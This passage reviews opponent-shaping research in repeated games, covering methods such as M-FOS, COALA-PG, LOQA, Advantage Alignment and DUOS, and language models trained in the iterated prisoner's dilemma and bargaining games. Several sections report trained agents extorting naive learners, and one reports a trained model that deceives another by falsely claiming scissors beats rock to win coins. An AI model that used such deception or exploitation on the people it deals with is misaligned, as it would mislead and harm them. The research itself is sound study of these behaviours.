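The payoffs may be part of the reason. Barnett and Burden used 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection, 5 for defecting alone and 0 for cooperating alone. With these payoffs, win-stay, lose-shift would require γ above (5 − 3)/(3 − 1) = 1 for players with one round of memory, the same threshold as in LOLA's game. Agents that see longer histories have other ways to sustain cooperation, but they can't rely on win-stay, lose-shift, the strategy Q-learners found in the milder games. Barnett and Burden did find mutual cooperation in some settings of their multi-agent experiments. They call these settings "oases" because they were isolated, and small changes to them brought defection back.

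## Shaping an opponent over many learning steps: from M-FOS to learned update rules

LOLA looks ahead by only one of its opponent's learning steps, or a few in the case of LOLA-DiCE, and it needs second derivatives to do so. Lu, Willi and colleagues (2022) argue in *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* that the short horizon prevents LOLA from guiding an opponent's long-term development, and that noisy second derivatives make its learning unstable. They also object that each LOLA learner wrongly assumes its partner is a naive learner. If these problems make LOLA fragile, a learner that considers the opponent's whole course of learning without using second derivatives should cooperate more reliably.

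### The opponent's training as one long game

Lu and colleagues' method, M-FOS, treats the opponent's training as a meta-game in which each move is the choice of a complete IPD strategy. On each move, the M-FOS player observes both players' current strategies, picks its next one and receives the resulting payoff, while the opponent takes a learning step. After 100 moves, both players start again from random strategies. M-FOS learns a neural network that maps the two current strategies to its own next strategy.

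M-FOS treats the opponent's learning as part of the environment, so ordinary trial and error can train the network. Lu and colleagues tried PPO and a genetic algorithm, which randomly alters many copies of the network and keeps the best ones. Neither method requires the opponent's learning rule, although M-FOS receives the opponent's exact strategy in the IPD.

The rewards below are per round, averaged over the 100 moves. The shares of cooperative moves follow from the game's payoffs.

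| Pairing | Rewards | Share of cooperative moves |
|---|---|---|
| LOLA and naive | −1.30, −1.52 | 55%, 63% |
| M-FOS and naive | −0.51, −2.14 | 40%, 95% |
| M-FOS and LOLA | −0.73, −2.09 | 36%, 82% |
| LOLA and LOLA | −1.09, −1.09 | 91%, 91% |
| M-FOS and M-FOS | −1.01, −1.01 | 99%, 99% |

The naive learner scores below −2 against M-FOS, even though it could guarantee itself −2 by always defecting. M-FOS plays tit-for-tat until the naive learner is cooperating, then keeps switching between an extortionate strategy and plain defection. The naive learner takes one gradient step at a time, so it can't adapt fast enough to the switches. When Lu and colleagues replaced it with an opponent that sees M-FOS's next strategy and plays the best reply, switching no longer worked, and M-FOS settled on extortion and earned −0.71.

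The result against LOLA depends on how Lu and colleagues trained the network. The table shows the result for the genetic algorithm, the better of their two methods. When they used PPO instead, M-FOS ended at −1.03 and LOLA at −1.02, close to full cooperation. So LOLA can be exploited, but a learner with the same long horizon and objective may also end up cooperating with it.

A long horizon alone doesn't lead two M-FOS players to cooperate either. In the meta-game, they act like two naive learners, and Lu and colleagues warn that such learning is unstable and depends heavily on the starting point. The researchers therefore trained each M-FOS player against naive learners first, then gradually replaced these with another M-FOS player. The final strategies were mostly tit-for-tat.

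This schedule seems to matter a great deal. Lee and colleagues trained M-FOS players with and without it and scored their self-play in the IPD on a scale from 0 for the worst entrant in their tournament to 1 for the best. Players trained only against naive learners scored 0.005, while those trained with the schedule scored 1.03. In the coin game, training with the schedule met their reproduction standard in only one of three seeds.

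Lee and colleagues also note that in the original IPD code, the naive learners disappear after 667 of 1,024 updates. The M-FOS players then train only with each other for about 350 updates, and at the end they still cooperate and punish defection. This is some evidence against both a collapse of cooperation and an erosion of reciprocity, though we can't tell from the final strategies whether reciprocity was still changing.

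### Crediting a move for what the opponent learns from it

Outside small games like the IPD, M-FOS has to estimate its gradient from play, which requires deciding how much credit a move deserves for its effect on the opponent's learning. *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* proposes a rule for this called COALA-PG. A naive learner typically plays a batch of B games in parallel, averages what it learned from them, and updates its strategy once before playing the next batch. A learning-aware player sees many batches in a row and can adapt its moves to everything that has happened so far.

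The rule makes each move more or less likely in proportion to

(R_now + R_later) / B

where R_now is the player's remaining reward in the current game and R_later is its reward in all later batches, summed over all B parallel games. The program adds up these contributions over all moves in all B games. A move affects the other parallel games only through the opponent's next learning step, so their rewards count only from the next batch on. The program doesn't need to differentiate the opponent's step, because its consequences show up in later rewards.

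Whether shaping works depends on the division by B, because a single move has only about 1/B of the influence on the opponent's averaged step. The version of M-FOS that learns from sampled play doesn't divide R_now by B, so with batches of 16 games it gives immediate rewards 16 times too much weight. In the paper's experiments with recurrent networks, groups trained with M-FOS's rule ended in defection and groups trained with COALA-PG cooperated. Lu and colleagues' own IPD results don't have this problem, because they used exact payoffs.

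### How extortion can turn into cooperation

The paper also analyses the IPD with exact gradients and policies that are tables of five probabilities. With b = 2 and c = 1, each payoff is 2 higher than in LOLA's game. When a learning-aware player maximises its total payoff over all of a naive opponent's learning, it learns to extort, even if it starts from always-defect. Across 64 seeds, its strategies closely matched a family of extortion strategies that Press and Dyson discovered in 2012.

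One member of the family cooperates after 5/7 of the other player's cooperative moves and never after a defection. Its degree of reciprocity r is 5/7, which is above c/b = 1/2, so the other player does best by always cooperating. The extortioner then gets 2 − 5/7 = 9/7 per round and the other player gets 10/7 − 1 = 3/7. In general, an extortioner can get χ times its partner's payoff by cooperating after a share (χ + 2)/(2χ + 1) of the partner's cooperative moves. However large χ is, that share never falls below one half, because the partner would otherwise stop cooperating.

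Two such extortioners who meet will soon both be defecting, since neither ever forgives. Their payoffs then look like those of two always-defectors, but their r is different. Each has r above c/b, so the plain gradient pushes the other toward more cooperation. In the paper's experiments, two learning-aware players who had learned to extort naive learners became cooperative once they were trained against each other.

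We can follow this with Wolfe and Plotkin's formulas, for identical players who take tiny steps and adjust their probabilities directly. (The calculation isn't from the paper.) The ratio of the two gradient components implies that (1 − p)² + q² stays constant as the players learn. From p = 5/7 and q = 0, they move along a circle to p = 1 and q = 2/7, where they cooperate fully and forgive some defections. Along the way, r dips from 5/7 to about 0.6, then returns to 5/7. For greedier extortioners, with χ above about 4.6, r falls to one half before cooperation is complete, and the gradient vanishes. With χ = 10, the players stop at 16% cooperation.

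### Taking the naive learners away

In a mixed group, each learning-aware player trains against naive learners, which give it a reason to reciprocate, and against other learning-aware players, which give it a reason to be less greedy. With exact gradients and 32 seeds, mixed groups learned to cooperate. A player in such a group gains from rewarding naive learners when they cooperate, so always-defect isn't an equilibrium. Players that started with only a 1% probability of cooperating in every situation first learned to shape the naive learners and then to cooperate with each other.

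Without naive learners in the group, the players ended in mutual defection. According to the paper, they could no longer observe others learning, so their gradients contained no information about how defection affects a partner's future strategy. For the tabular players, the paper computes the gradient against another learning-aware player in the ordinary way, holding that player's strategy fixed. Without naive opponents, these players therefore update as naive learners do, and like most pairs of naive learners, they fail to learn to cooperate.

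The results from players that switched from extorting naive learners to playing each other suggest that naive learners are needed to create reciprocity but not to turn it into cooperation. Naive learners might be needed again later to maintain it, because the plain gradient favours forgiveness once both players reciprocate. The closest test in the paper started mixed groups at tit-for-tat and tracked all five parameters over 8 seeds. The players moved away from strict tit-for-tat, but towards strategies that shaped naive learners faster, and they still cooperated fully with each other. No corresponding run removed the naive learners after cooperation had begun and then tracked how the players responded to defection over a long time.

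In the experiments with sampled play, the players were recurrent networks that had to infer from the other player's moves what kind of opponent they faced. Three quarters of their opponents were naive learners. Over five seeds, COALA-PG players extorted the naive learners and cooperated with each other, but they defected when none of their opponents were naive. A COALA-PG player could also get an M-FOS player to cooperate, and both earned about 0.85 per round, where full cooperation earns 1.

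Lee and colleagues had to reconstruct the method because no code was available. Their version extorted naive learners as described, and even learned faster than the original. But they had difficulty reproducing the benefit of training in a mixed group, which matters most here: they recovered only 3.5% of the expected improvement, where they had required half. Their reconstruction may differ from the original in some important detail. Still, the evidence for mixed groups with sampled play comes from few independent runs, whereas the exact-gradient result is easy to check by calculation.

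### Looking further ahead makes LOLA worse

The same analysis produced the earlier explanation of LOLA, in which its incentives depend on the number of look-ahead steps. LOLA has both of the incentives that a mixed group provides when it uses few steps, but only the incentive to extort remains when it uses many.

Two further experiments support this. In the first, a new naive learner trained against a frozen LOLA policy that had been trained with 20 look-ahead steps. The LOLA policy extorted the naive learner into cooperating on unfair terms, which an always-defect policy could not have done. The low payoffs of two such LOLA learners therefore came from mutual extortion. The second experiment mixed the plain gradient into LOLA's update, as a substitute for playing against a real extortioner. This improved results with many look-ahead steps. The plain gradient had a weight of zero in runs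 with one or two look-ahead steps and 60% in runs with 20.

In these results, a longer horizon helps a player exploit a naive learner, as M-FOS does, but makes two LOLA learners less likely to cooperate. This counts against the idea that LOLA fails because its horizon is too short.

The evidence about second derivatives is less clear. DiCE's comparison with the original LOLA showed that noise in the estimates can prevent cooperation. But LOLA-DiCE also uses second derivatives, and in the COALA-PG experiments it reached cooperation with recurrent networks and sampled play, as it had with exact gradients. Zhao and colleagues' LOLA-DiCE players, also with recurrent networks, often learned to defect. The two studies differ in network type, payoff scale and game length, among other things, so we can't tell why their results disagree.

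### Shaping through the opponent's values

LOQA, the method that Aghajohari and colleagues compared with POLA, predicts the opponent's moves from their Q-values instead of simulating learning steps. If Q₂(s, b) is the opponent's value for move b in situation s, the assumed probability of that move is

exp Q₂(s, b) / (sum of exp Q₂(s, b′) over all moves b′)

These values depend on how the player responds. If the player becomes more likely to defect after a defection, defecting becomes less valuable to the opponent, so the model predicts that the opponent will defect less. LOQA adds this predicted change to the plain gradient. This requires only the first derivative of the opponent's values with respect to the player's own parameters, which LOQA can estimate from the games it has already played.

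Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, reduced this to a short formula. It uses advantages, which measure how much better or worse a round's moves are for a player than it expected in that situation. Write A₁(t) and A₂(t) for the two players' advantages in round t. An ordinary gradient learner makes its move in round t more likely in proportion to A₁(t). Advantage Alignment replaces A₁(t) with

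A₁(t) + βγ × (sum over earlier rounds k of γ^(t−k) A₁(k)) × A₂(t)

where β sets the strength of shaping. The sum is positive if the game has recently gone better than expected for player 1. In that case, the player becomes more likely to repeat moves that benefit the opponent. If the game has gone badly, it becomes more likely to repeat moves that hurt the opponent.

Suppose β = 1 and γ = 0.9, and the opponent's behaviour gave player 1 an advantage of −1 in each of the last two rounds. The discounted sum is −0.9 − 0.81 = −1.71. If player 1 now defects, with advantages of 0.5 for itself and −1 for the opponent, the formula gives 0.5 + 0.9 × 1.71 = 2.04, so defection becomes much more likely. If player 1's advantage had been +1 in each of the last two rounds, the result would be −1.04, and the same defection would become less likely. The extra term therefore rewards player 1 for returning both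 favours and harm.

The formula contains no second derivatives, and adding it to PPO requires changing only one quantity. It also extends easily to larger groups. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) adds one such term for each other player. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) uses the method to train language models.

Duque and colleagues prove that LOLA's shaping term can be written as a similar product of advantages, under a restrictive assumption about how the opponent's policy depends on its parameters. LOQA's term differs from theirs only in multiplying each past advantage by one minus the probability of the opponent's move in that round. When the opponent cooperates 99.9% of the time, that factor is 0.001 in almost every round, so LOQA's influence weakens as cooperation becomes consistent.

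Advantage Alignment drops the factor, but its term fades too. If both players always cooperate, every round goes as expected and all advantages are zero. Duque and colleagues prove that the term vanishes at every Nash equilibrium. They present this as a strength because the method won't push players away from a stable outcome, whereas LOLA does so in the tandem game. But the term also vanishes when both players always defect, an outcome that LOLA's shaping term helps them leave. The formula also does nothing to maintain players' readiness to punish once defections have stopped.

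Aghajohari and colleagues noted that LOQA players retaliated less once their games consisted entirely of cooperation. This is one of the few direct reports of reciprocity eroding in a shaping method. They had trained a table of five probabilities for 4,500 iterations and got a strategy similar to tit-for-tat, but less strict. They think this is partly because their formula for the opponent's move never quite reaches a probability of 0 or 1. They don't say how far r fell or whether defection would have followed.

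LOQA also trains each player against earlier versions of itself, which might slow the erosion because some of those versions presumably still defect. In the coin game, players trained without these earlier versions cooperated less with each other and were easier for an always-defector to exploit. Still, Aghajohari and colleagues didn't consider the earlier versions essential.

Duque and colleagues report that Advantage Alignment consistently led to a strategy resembling tit-for-tat in the IPD. They used recurrent networks, games of 16 rounds and a discount factor of 0.9, and averaged the probability of cooperation in each situation over 10 seeds. Because they tested reciprocity at the end of training, their results would reveal exploitable cooperation but not whether cooperation had collapsed and recovered earlier.

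Lee and colleagues couldn't reliably reproduce the IPD results of LOQA or Advantage Alignment. LOQA passed in one of three seeds with the settings in its paper and in none of three with those in its released code. Advantage Alignment passed in none of six seeds, three with LOLA's payoffs and three with all payoffs raised by 1.5. Lee and colleagues had to rebuild Advantage Alignment on LOQA's code without knowing the original payoffs, so a wrong setting could explain its failures. Even so, the results suggest that these methods are still sensitive to settings and seeds without second derivatives.

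### Opponents that adapt within a single game

In a mixed group, naive learners serve as opponents that adapt. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, argue that the learners can fill this role for each other if they adapt during a game. A recurrent network can do so through in-context learning, which means it responds differently in round 50 than in round 5 because of what it has seen, even though its weights haven't changed.

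Their learners played IPD games of 100 rounds, half of them against another learner and half against a random memory-one strategy. The learners did not know which kind of opponent they had, so they had to find out during the game and choose a suitable reply. The group included no naive learners, and no learning rule accounted for the opponent's updates.

Weis and colleagues tested two training methods. A2C, a standard method, increases the probability of moves with a positive advantage. Predictive policy improvement (PPI) trains a network to predict whole games, including the player's own moves. Before each move, the player uses the network to simulate 15 more rounds and shifts probability towards moves that do well. It then adds the new games to its training data and retrains the network from scratch on the full set. Across 10 seeds, both kinds of learner ended up cooperating with each other.

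Cooperation disappeared in both of their ablations, which are repetitions of the experiment with one element changed. In one, the learners played only against other learners. In the other, they still met random strategies but knew from the start who they were facing. Both led to mutual defection. The second is the more informative, because the variety of opponents was the same and only the need to identify them had gone. (For PPI, the first ablation also replaced the initial training data with random moves, so it changed two things at once.)

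Weis and colleagues then tested their explanation in stages:

- Learners trained only against random strategies found the best reply to a new opponent within a single game.
- When they froze such a learner and trained a new one against it, the new learner extorted it, earning about 0.9 per round with PPI and 1.25 with A2C. Full cooperation is worth 1 to each player.
- When two extortioners trained against each other, they became more cooperative, both within each game and from one training step to the next.

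The chain convincingly shows that this route to cooperation exists, but it is less certain that the mixed group takes it. Some random strategies reciprocate, so learners could also discover from them that cooperating can increase their reward, then try it with unidentified opponents. If learners knew who they were facing, they could treat the two kinds of opponent differently, which would explain the second ablation equally well. Removing only the reciprocating strategies from the random ones could test this.

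In the last stage, pairs of extortioners trained with A2C at first became cooperative, but with further training some returned to mutual defection, depending on the seed. Weis and colleagues, who ran five seeds, attribute this to unstable training. The PPI pairs didn't collapse, possibly because PPI keeps retraining on all its old games, including ones with plenty of defection, so the network doesn't forget how to respond to it. A2C learns only from recent games, and by the last stage there were no random strategies left to practise on. If forgetting causes the collapse, the A2C players should stop punishing defection some time before their cooperation breaks down. One could check this by matching copies of them saved during training with a player who defects.

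### A learned update rule

LOLA uses a learning rule derived by hand. For their method, DUOS, Lee and colleagues instead trained a neural network to be the learning rule. After each match of 20 rounds, the network receives the player's own record for each of the five situations: how often it occurred, how often the opponent cooperated there, the player's average reward and its current probability of cooperating. The network then outputs a number between −1 and 1 for each situation, which the program adds to the sigmoid parameter. The player never sees the opponent's strategy, payoffs or learning rule.

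To find a good rule, Lee and colleagues added small random changes to the network's outputs and reinforced those that led to higher payoffs over a lifetime of 100 matches. At first, they put 40% of the training weight on games against a copy of the same rule, 40% on games against naive learners, and 10% each on games against players who almost always cooperate and players who almost always defect. Later they added opponents trained to exploit the rule.

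DUOS exploits a naive learner much as M-FOS does. By the last of 50 matches, the naive learner cooperated in 93% of rounds and DUOS in only 16%. When Lee and colleagues repeated the lifetimes using DUOS's final strategy from the start, the naive learner cooperated in only 14% of rounds. The earlier cooperation must therefore have come from the way DUOS changed its strategy over time, since a fixed extortion strategy would have worked without such changes.

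Two DUOS players cooperated in 93.4% of all rounds and in 99.8% by the end, including pairs whose rules came from different training runs. But the training objective helped, because in games between copies each player received the average of both payoffs and so gained nothing by exploiting the other. Averaging payoffs makes sense when both players share a rule, but separately trained learners face a different problem.

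It also explains why one version of DUOS did not need naive learners. Lee and colleagues trained this version only against copies of itself, and it still reached full cooperation by the tenth match. The mix of opponents that COALA-PG depends on is therefore not always necessary. It matters when each learner improves its own payoff and nothing else rewards it for learning to reciprocate.

Lee and colleagues compared DUOS with LOLA in four repeated games, including stag hunt, where both players do best by hunting a stag together but a lone stag hunter gets nothing. For chicken and stag hunt, DUOS reused the rule it had learned in the IPD. Each cell gives DUOS's result first and LOLA's second, and the last two columns use the same 0-to-1 scale as before.

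| Game | Reward when they met | Tournament score | Self-play score |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPD | 2.58, 2.76 | 1.00, 0.66 | 1.00, 0.43 |
| Matching pennies | 0.16, −0.16 | 0.84, 0.35 | not scored |
| Chicken | 2.44, 2.54 | 0.83, 0.69 | 1.00, 0.52 |
| Stag hunt | 3.56, 3.47 | 0.73, 0.87 | 0.88, 0.55 |

DUOS's clearest advantage over LOLA is in self-play. When DUOS and LOLA met in the IPD, they cooperated most of the time, and LOLA earned slightly more. DUOS won the IPD tournament mainly because it earned 3.96 per round against naive learners, while LOLA earned 2.90. The comparison covers only one setting of LOLA, with δ = η = 1 in every game, and LOLA had to infer its opponents' strategies. Given how much LOLA's results vary with η, another setting might have narrowed or widened the gap.

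In the coin game, DUOS didn't learn to shape its opponents. The game has too many situations to give each its own number, so the network could only keep, weaken or reverse the plain gradient, depending on who had collected which coins. It learned to leave the gradient almost unchanged, and DUOS came third of five. Lee and colleagues think this form of rule is too limited for shaping.

The self-play results show no collapse in the IPD, but they cover only 50 matches. To test for exploitation, Lee and colleagues trained a new opponent against the finished rule over lifetimes of 100 matches. It earned only 0.08 per round more than tit-for-tat did, in a game where full cooperation is worth 3. The rule therefore doesn't seem to produce players who forgive too much. However, this opponent was present from the first match, when a DUOS player is still learning from its defections. A stricter test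 would let two DUOS players cooperate for several hundred matches and then replace one with a defector.

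## Language models trained in repeated dilemmas

The learners in the earlier cases mostly began with random or indifferent strategies, so any cooperation had to come from training. A language model has already learned habits from large amounts of text and from instruction tuning, and these often include cooperating. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the model to raise its payoff, which may preserve the initial cooperation or remove it. The outcome depends largely on whether a model that cooperates at the start also punishes defection.

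### Cooperative habits without reciprocity

*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* trained one small model, gemma-2-2b-it, which has two billion parameters. The prompt contains the payoffs and the previous round's moves, and the model answers with one letter. Mutual cooperation gives each player 3 points and mutual defection gives each 1. A player who defects alone gets 4, and the other gets 0. This is a donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, with 1 point added to each player's payoff every round, so the threshold for r is one third without discounting.

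The model's initial habits depend heavily on which letters stand for the two moves. The researchers checked all 325 pairs of capital letters and picked three pairs to get initial cooperation rates of roughly 75%, 50% and 25%. These are the model's probabilities of cooperating before any training, with its own last move first:

| Letters (cooperate, defect) | Target | Opening | After CC | After CD | After DC | After DD |
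|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H, K | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| N, Y | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.38 | 0.87 | 0.58 | 0.77 |
| I, X | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.75 | 0.34 | 0.24 |

None of the three players reciprocates. After cooperating, the first is equally likely to cooperate again whether its opponent cooperated or defected, while the other two are about 50 percentage points more likely to cooperate again if their opponent defected. A naive learner earns more by defecting against any of them.

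In the main experiment the moves were C and D, and the model again cooperated often at first. But two naive learners, each training its own copy with PPO, ended in mutual defection in all five seeds, with a payoff of 1.00 each. If the model reciprocated as little with these letters as with the others, the learners had no reciprocity to lose and simply discovered that defecting went unpunished.

### Ordinary training in larger models

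*Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* found the same drift in Qwen, Llama and Gemma models with four to eight billion parameters. Each model played ten-round games against itself. The prompts called the moves A and B and did not mention the prisoner's dilemma, so that the model couldn't just recall what it had read about the game. The models were trained with GRPO, which is a naive learning rule when used this way. It reinforces moves from games that went better than the average of a comparable group.

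All the models began the IPD with average rewards above 1, the payoff for mutual defection, and drifted down towards it. Starting above 1 is only weak evidence of cooperative habits, because two players who choose by coin toss would average 2.25 with this study's payoffs (3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 5 for a lone defector and 0 for the other player).

The researchers also built two bargaining games in which players repeatedly divide items. In Split No-Comm, both players know what each item is worth to each of them. They simultaneously propose how much to keep, and if their requests add up to more than is available, each gets a share in proportion to its request. In Trust-and-Split, each player knows only its own hand in a round of rock-paper-scissors. The player with the winning hand values each coin at 10, and the other values it at 1. They exchange messages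 before making their proposals. In both games, the players' combined payoff is highest when each item goes to whoever values it more.

Ordinary training led to greedy play in both games. In Split No-Comm, the models learned to ask for the maximum of everything, even items that were worth more to the other player. In Trust-and-Split, they reported their hands honestly and then tried to take all the coins. The Qwen models briefly did better than greedy players before falling back, while the Llama and Gemma models went straight to greedy play. The Qwen runs come closest to a collapse of cooperation, although the models may not have reached cooperation during such a short rise.

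### One language model shapes another

*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* then replaced one of the naive learners with a shaper. Its method, ShapeLLM, follows M-FOS in treating the opponent's training as one long game, but puts all the information the shaper needs into its prompt. The prompt contains the last round's moves and a running count of how often each of the four outcomes has occurred. The shaper never sees the opponent's weights and can detect the opponent's learning only through changes in its behavior.

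In each training trial, the pair played five consecutive 20-round games, with five such series running in parallel. The naive learner updated after every game, while the shaper updated only at the end of the trial, to increase its total payoff across all five games. After 200 to 300 epochs of training, each pair played 100 test games.

The table gives average payoffs per round over five seeds. The cooperation rates in the last column follow from the payoffs.

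| Naive opponent | Shaper's payoff | Opponent's payoff | Cooperative moves (shaper, opponent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letters C and D | 3.96 | 0.10 | 3%, over 99% |
| Starts near 75% cooperation | 3.99 | 0.01 | under 1%, over 99% |
| Starts near 50% | 3.95 | 0.04 | 1%, 99% |
| Starts near 25% | 3.98 | 0.07 | 2%, about 100% |

This exploitation is more extreme than extortion. In this game, an extortioner has to reciprocate at least a third of its partner's cooperative moves, so its payoff can't exceed 3.67 and the partner gets at least 1. The naive learners here got almost nothing and could have earned more at any time by defecting.

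The shaper reached this point in three phases. It first cut its cooperation sharply, then held it steady while the opponent kept cooperating, and finally reduced it slowly to almost zero. By then the opponent hardly ever defected, so it had little chance to learn that defecting would earn more reward. This may be why the exploitation lasted, but that is a conjecture. Training the opponent further against a frozen shaper would show how long it takes to escape the exploitation.

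The extra information in the prompt does not explain the result. When the researchers gave one of two naive learners a count of the outcomes in the current game, both still ended at 1.00.

The method's reliability did depend on the prompt. Presenting the payoffs as a table lowered the shaper's payoff to 3.50 and raised the opponent's to 0.53. Listing the two moves in reverse order made both players start out cooperating in 99% of rounds, and in some runs their strategies then stayed the same. The cooperative habit from pretraining apparently survived in those runs because the learners almost never tried anything else. Such cooperation is no more robust than that of two players who always cooperate. The researchers had to add a bonus for varied play, after which the shaper earned 3.99.

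### Why shapers stop cooperating sooner with cooperative opponents

Shapers reduced their cooperation faster, and to a lower final level, when the opponent was more cooperative at the start. According to the paper, an opponent inclined to defect needs a longer period of encouragement before the shaper can exploit it. Each cooperative move lowers the shaper's score by 1 point, so it is worth making only if it keeps the opponent cooperating or teaches it to. An opponent that already cooperates unconditionally needs little teaching.

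That reasoning fits the incentives, but the experiment doesn't isolate their effect. The researchers tuned the shaper separately for each opponent, including PPO's clipping range, which limits how far an update can usefully change the probability of a move. The range was 0.2 against the most cooperative opponent, 0.005 against the middle one and 0.0001 against the least cooperative, so the shapers that changed fastest also had the loosest limits. The opponents' final payoffs of 0.01, 0.04 and 0.07 are also too close to confirm a trend, since their 95% confidence intervals overlap. And the "50%" opponent cooperates with an average probability of 0.66 across the five situations. Using the same training settings against all three opponents would be a fairer test.

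A shaper can also lead a naive learner to mutual cooperation if the shaper's own payoffs favour it. When the researchers raised the shaper's payoff for mutual cooperation from 3 to 6 and left the naive learner's payoffs unchanged, the naive learner earned 2.86 per round, close to the 3 from full cooperation. Rewarding the shaper with the sum of both players' payoffs instead led it to cooperate while its opponent defected.

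All of these experiments paired a shaper with a naive learner. They show that one small language model can steer the training of a copy of itself, but none tested two shapers against each other, the setting in which M-FOS players and LOLA learners reached cooperation.

### Adapting Advantage Alignment

*Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* trained shaping models against each other using Advantage Alignment. The method needs an estimate of how much better than expected each round went for each player. Small-network versions get this from a second network that predicts future payoffs, but such predictions tend to be unreliable for language models. The researchers instead had the models play a group of games with the same random events, such as the same hands of rock-paper-scissors. A player's advantage in a given round is its discounted payoff from that round on, minus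 the average discounted payoff from the same round on in the group's other games.

They also let the current model play half of its games, on average, against earlier versions of itself. Storing many versions takes little space because training changes only a small set of added weights, called a LoRA adapter, and leaves the original model unchanged. The method uses both players' payoffs during training, but the finished model plays using only what it can observe.

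The researchers tried three values of β, the strength of the shaping term, and chose the smallest that reliably led away from greedy play. This was 0.5 in the IPD, 1 in Split No-Comm and 2 in Trust-and-Split. If β is too large, the shaping term dominates the player's own payoff. The term contains a product of the two players' advantages, so a model can then increase it by doing badly while the other player also does badly.

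The researchers trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct with eight seeds per game. One run on a single H100 took about six hours for the IPD, 12 for Split No-Comm and 48 for Trust-and-Split. In the IPD, the trained models cooperated with each other and with an always-cooperator. They defected against an always-defector after losing the first round. A separate test with three seeds gave 2.96 points per round out of a possible 3. Defecting in only the last of the ten rounds would have lowered this to 2.8, so the models mostly cooperated to the end.

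The next table shows average payoffs in the bargaining games. In Split No-Comm, the "greedy" and "cooperative" players followed fixed rules. In Trust-and-Split, they were models trained with ordinary GRPO, and the cooperative models were rewarded with the sum of both players' payoffs.

| Pairing | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|
| Two shaping-trained models | 109.8 each | 41.6 each |
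| Two greedy players | 82.5 each | 27.5 each |
| Shaping-trained and greedy | 82.0, 86.5 | 26.2, 30.0 |
| Cooperative and greedy | 68.3, 141.7 | 17.5, 50.6 |
| Shaping-trained and cooperative | 134, 102.7 | 44.9, 37.1 |

The shaping-trained models lost little to greedy players, whereas unconditional cooperators lost a lot. The models also took some advantage of unconditional cooperators, as we would expect from training on their own payoff.

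Removing the shaping term (β = 0) made every run greedy in all three games, even though the models still trained against their earlier versions. Leaving out the earlier versions made little difference in the IPD or Trust-and-Split but lowered the Split No-Comm score from 111 to 83, the greedy level. Leaving out the comparison between games with the same random events lowered the Trust-and-Split score from 41 to 27. Each test used three seeds.

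### Seeds that stayed greedy

The averages for the shaping-trained models combine two groups of seeds. In each bargaining game, two of the eight seeds ended with the same payoff as greedy players. If those two earned 27.5 in Trust-and-Split, the other six must have averaged about 46, close to the 49.9 that the cooperative models earned with each other. In the IPD, one seed was unstable.

In Split No-Comm, the two poor seeds never rose above the greedy payoff, so they failed to find cooperation rather than losing it. The researchers point to a technical fault in the poor runs. The probabilities the program computed when generating text no longer matched those it used for learning, which spoiled the gradients. The models' language then drifted, and they often broke the required answer format. This fault is unrelated to the dilemma's incentives, but it developed only "eventually", so we can't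 be sure it caused the greedy play.

Training that succeeded with Qwen failed with Olmo3 7B Instruct. Three Olmo runs in Trust-and-Split used the settings chosen for Qwen, and all broke down after roughly 400 steps, when the outputs became increasingly random and then malformed. Separate tuning for Olmo might have prevented this.

### A partner trained to exploit

A greedy player that never varies its behaviour is an easy test, so the researchers froze a model and used ordinary GRPO to train a new partner to earn as much as possible against it in Trust-and-Split.

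Against GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model that had no training in this game and ran at low reasoning effort, the partner began to profit after about 50 steps, and its average lead over three seeds kept growing. Some of its gains came from deception. For instance, when the partner had scissors and GPT-OSS-120B had rock, the partner claimed that scissors beat rock and that it should therefore get the coins, and GPT-OSS-120B accepted this. In a single run against GPT-5 nano, the partner also began to profit, after about 150 steps, and its lead kept growing.

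Against the shaping-trained Qwen models, partners learned to cooperate instead, on average over eight seeds. This is good evidence that the models reciprocated strongly enough to make cooperation the more rewarding choice, at least among the strategies the partners tried. But the models' weights were frozen, so their reciprocity could not erode during the test. It is not known whether it would last through much longer training among partners who all cooperate. The same question remains open for small networks trained with Advantage Alignment.

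### Who the model trains with

The opponent also matters when only one side learns. In *Narrow RL Induces Broad Behavior Changes in LLMs*, Jiao, Kozlowski and Evans trained a language model to maximise its payoff in the IPD against a cooperative opponent, and it learned to defect. Afterwards it also made more selfish choices outside the IPD, such as in the dictator game, where one player alone decides how to split a sum of money.

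A different reward can reverse the effect. *Pedagogical Games* fine-tuned language models with explicit moral rewards in numerical games and reduced their harmful actions in unrelated interactive environments by up to 35%. This worked only after training in repeated public goods games, where players contribute to a common pot, and not after training in two-player reciprocity games. Cooperation learned in an IPD may therefore transfer less well than cooperation learned in a group.

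General training also changes the habits a model starts with. *Coopshift* (2026) measured cooperation in five games at seven stages of one model family's training, from the base model through human-preference training to reinforcement learning on mathematics and code. None of these stages trained the model in a dilemma. Across several families, the study found that such later training strengthens models' tendency to cooperate less when they see a longer history of play. A cooperation rate measured in short games may therefore overstate how cooperative a model will be when it starts training in long ones.

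Weis and colleagues suggest that ordinary reinforcement learning could be enough for language models to learn to cooperate, because these models already adapt within a conversation and training can expose them to many kinds of partner. Their own evidence comes from small sequence models in the IPD. In the runs with β = 0, the models played against their earlier versions and still became greedy. This doesn't contradict Weis and colleagues, because earlier versions of a model that is drifting towards defection offer little variety. A closer test would keep GRPO unchanged and have a language model play half its games against unidentified random memory-one strategies, as Weis and colleagues' learners did.
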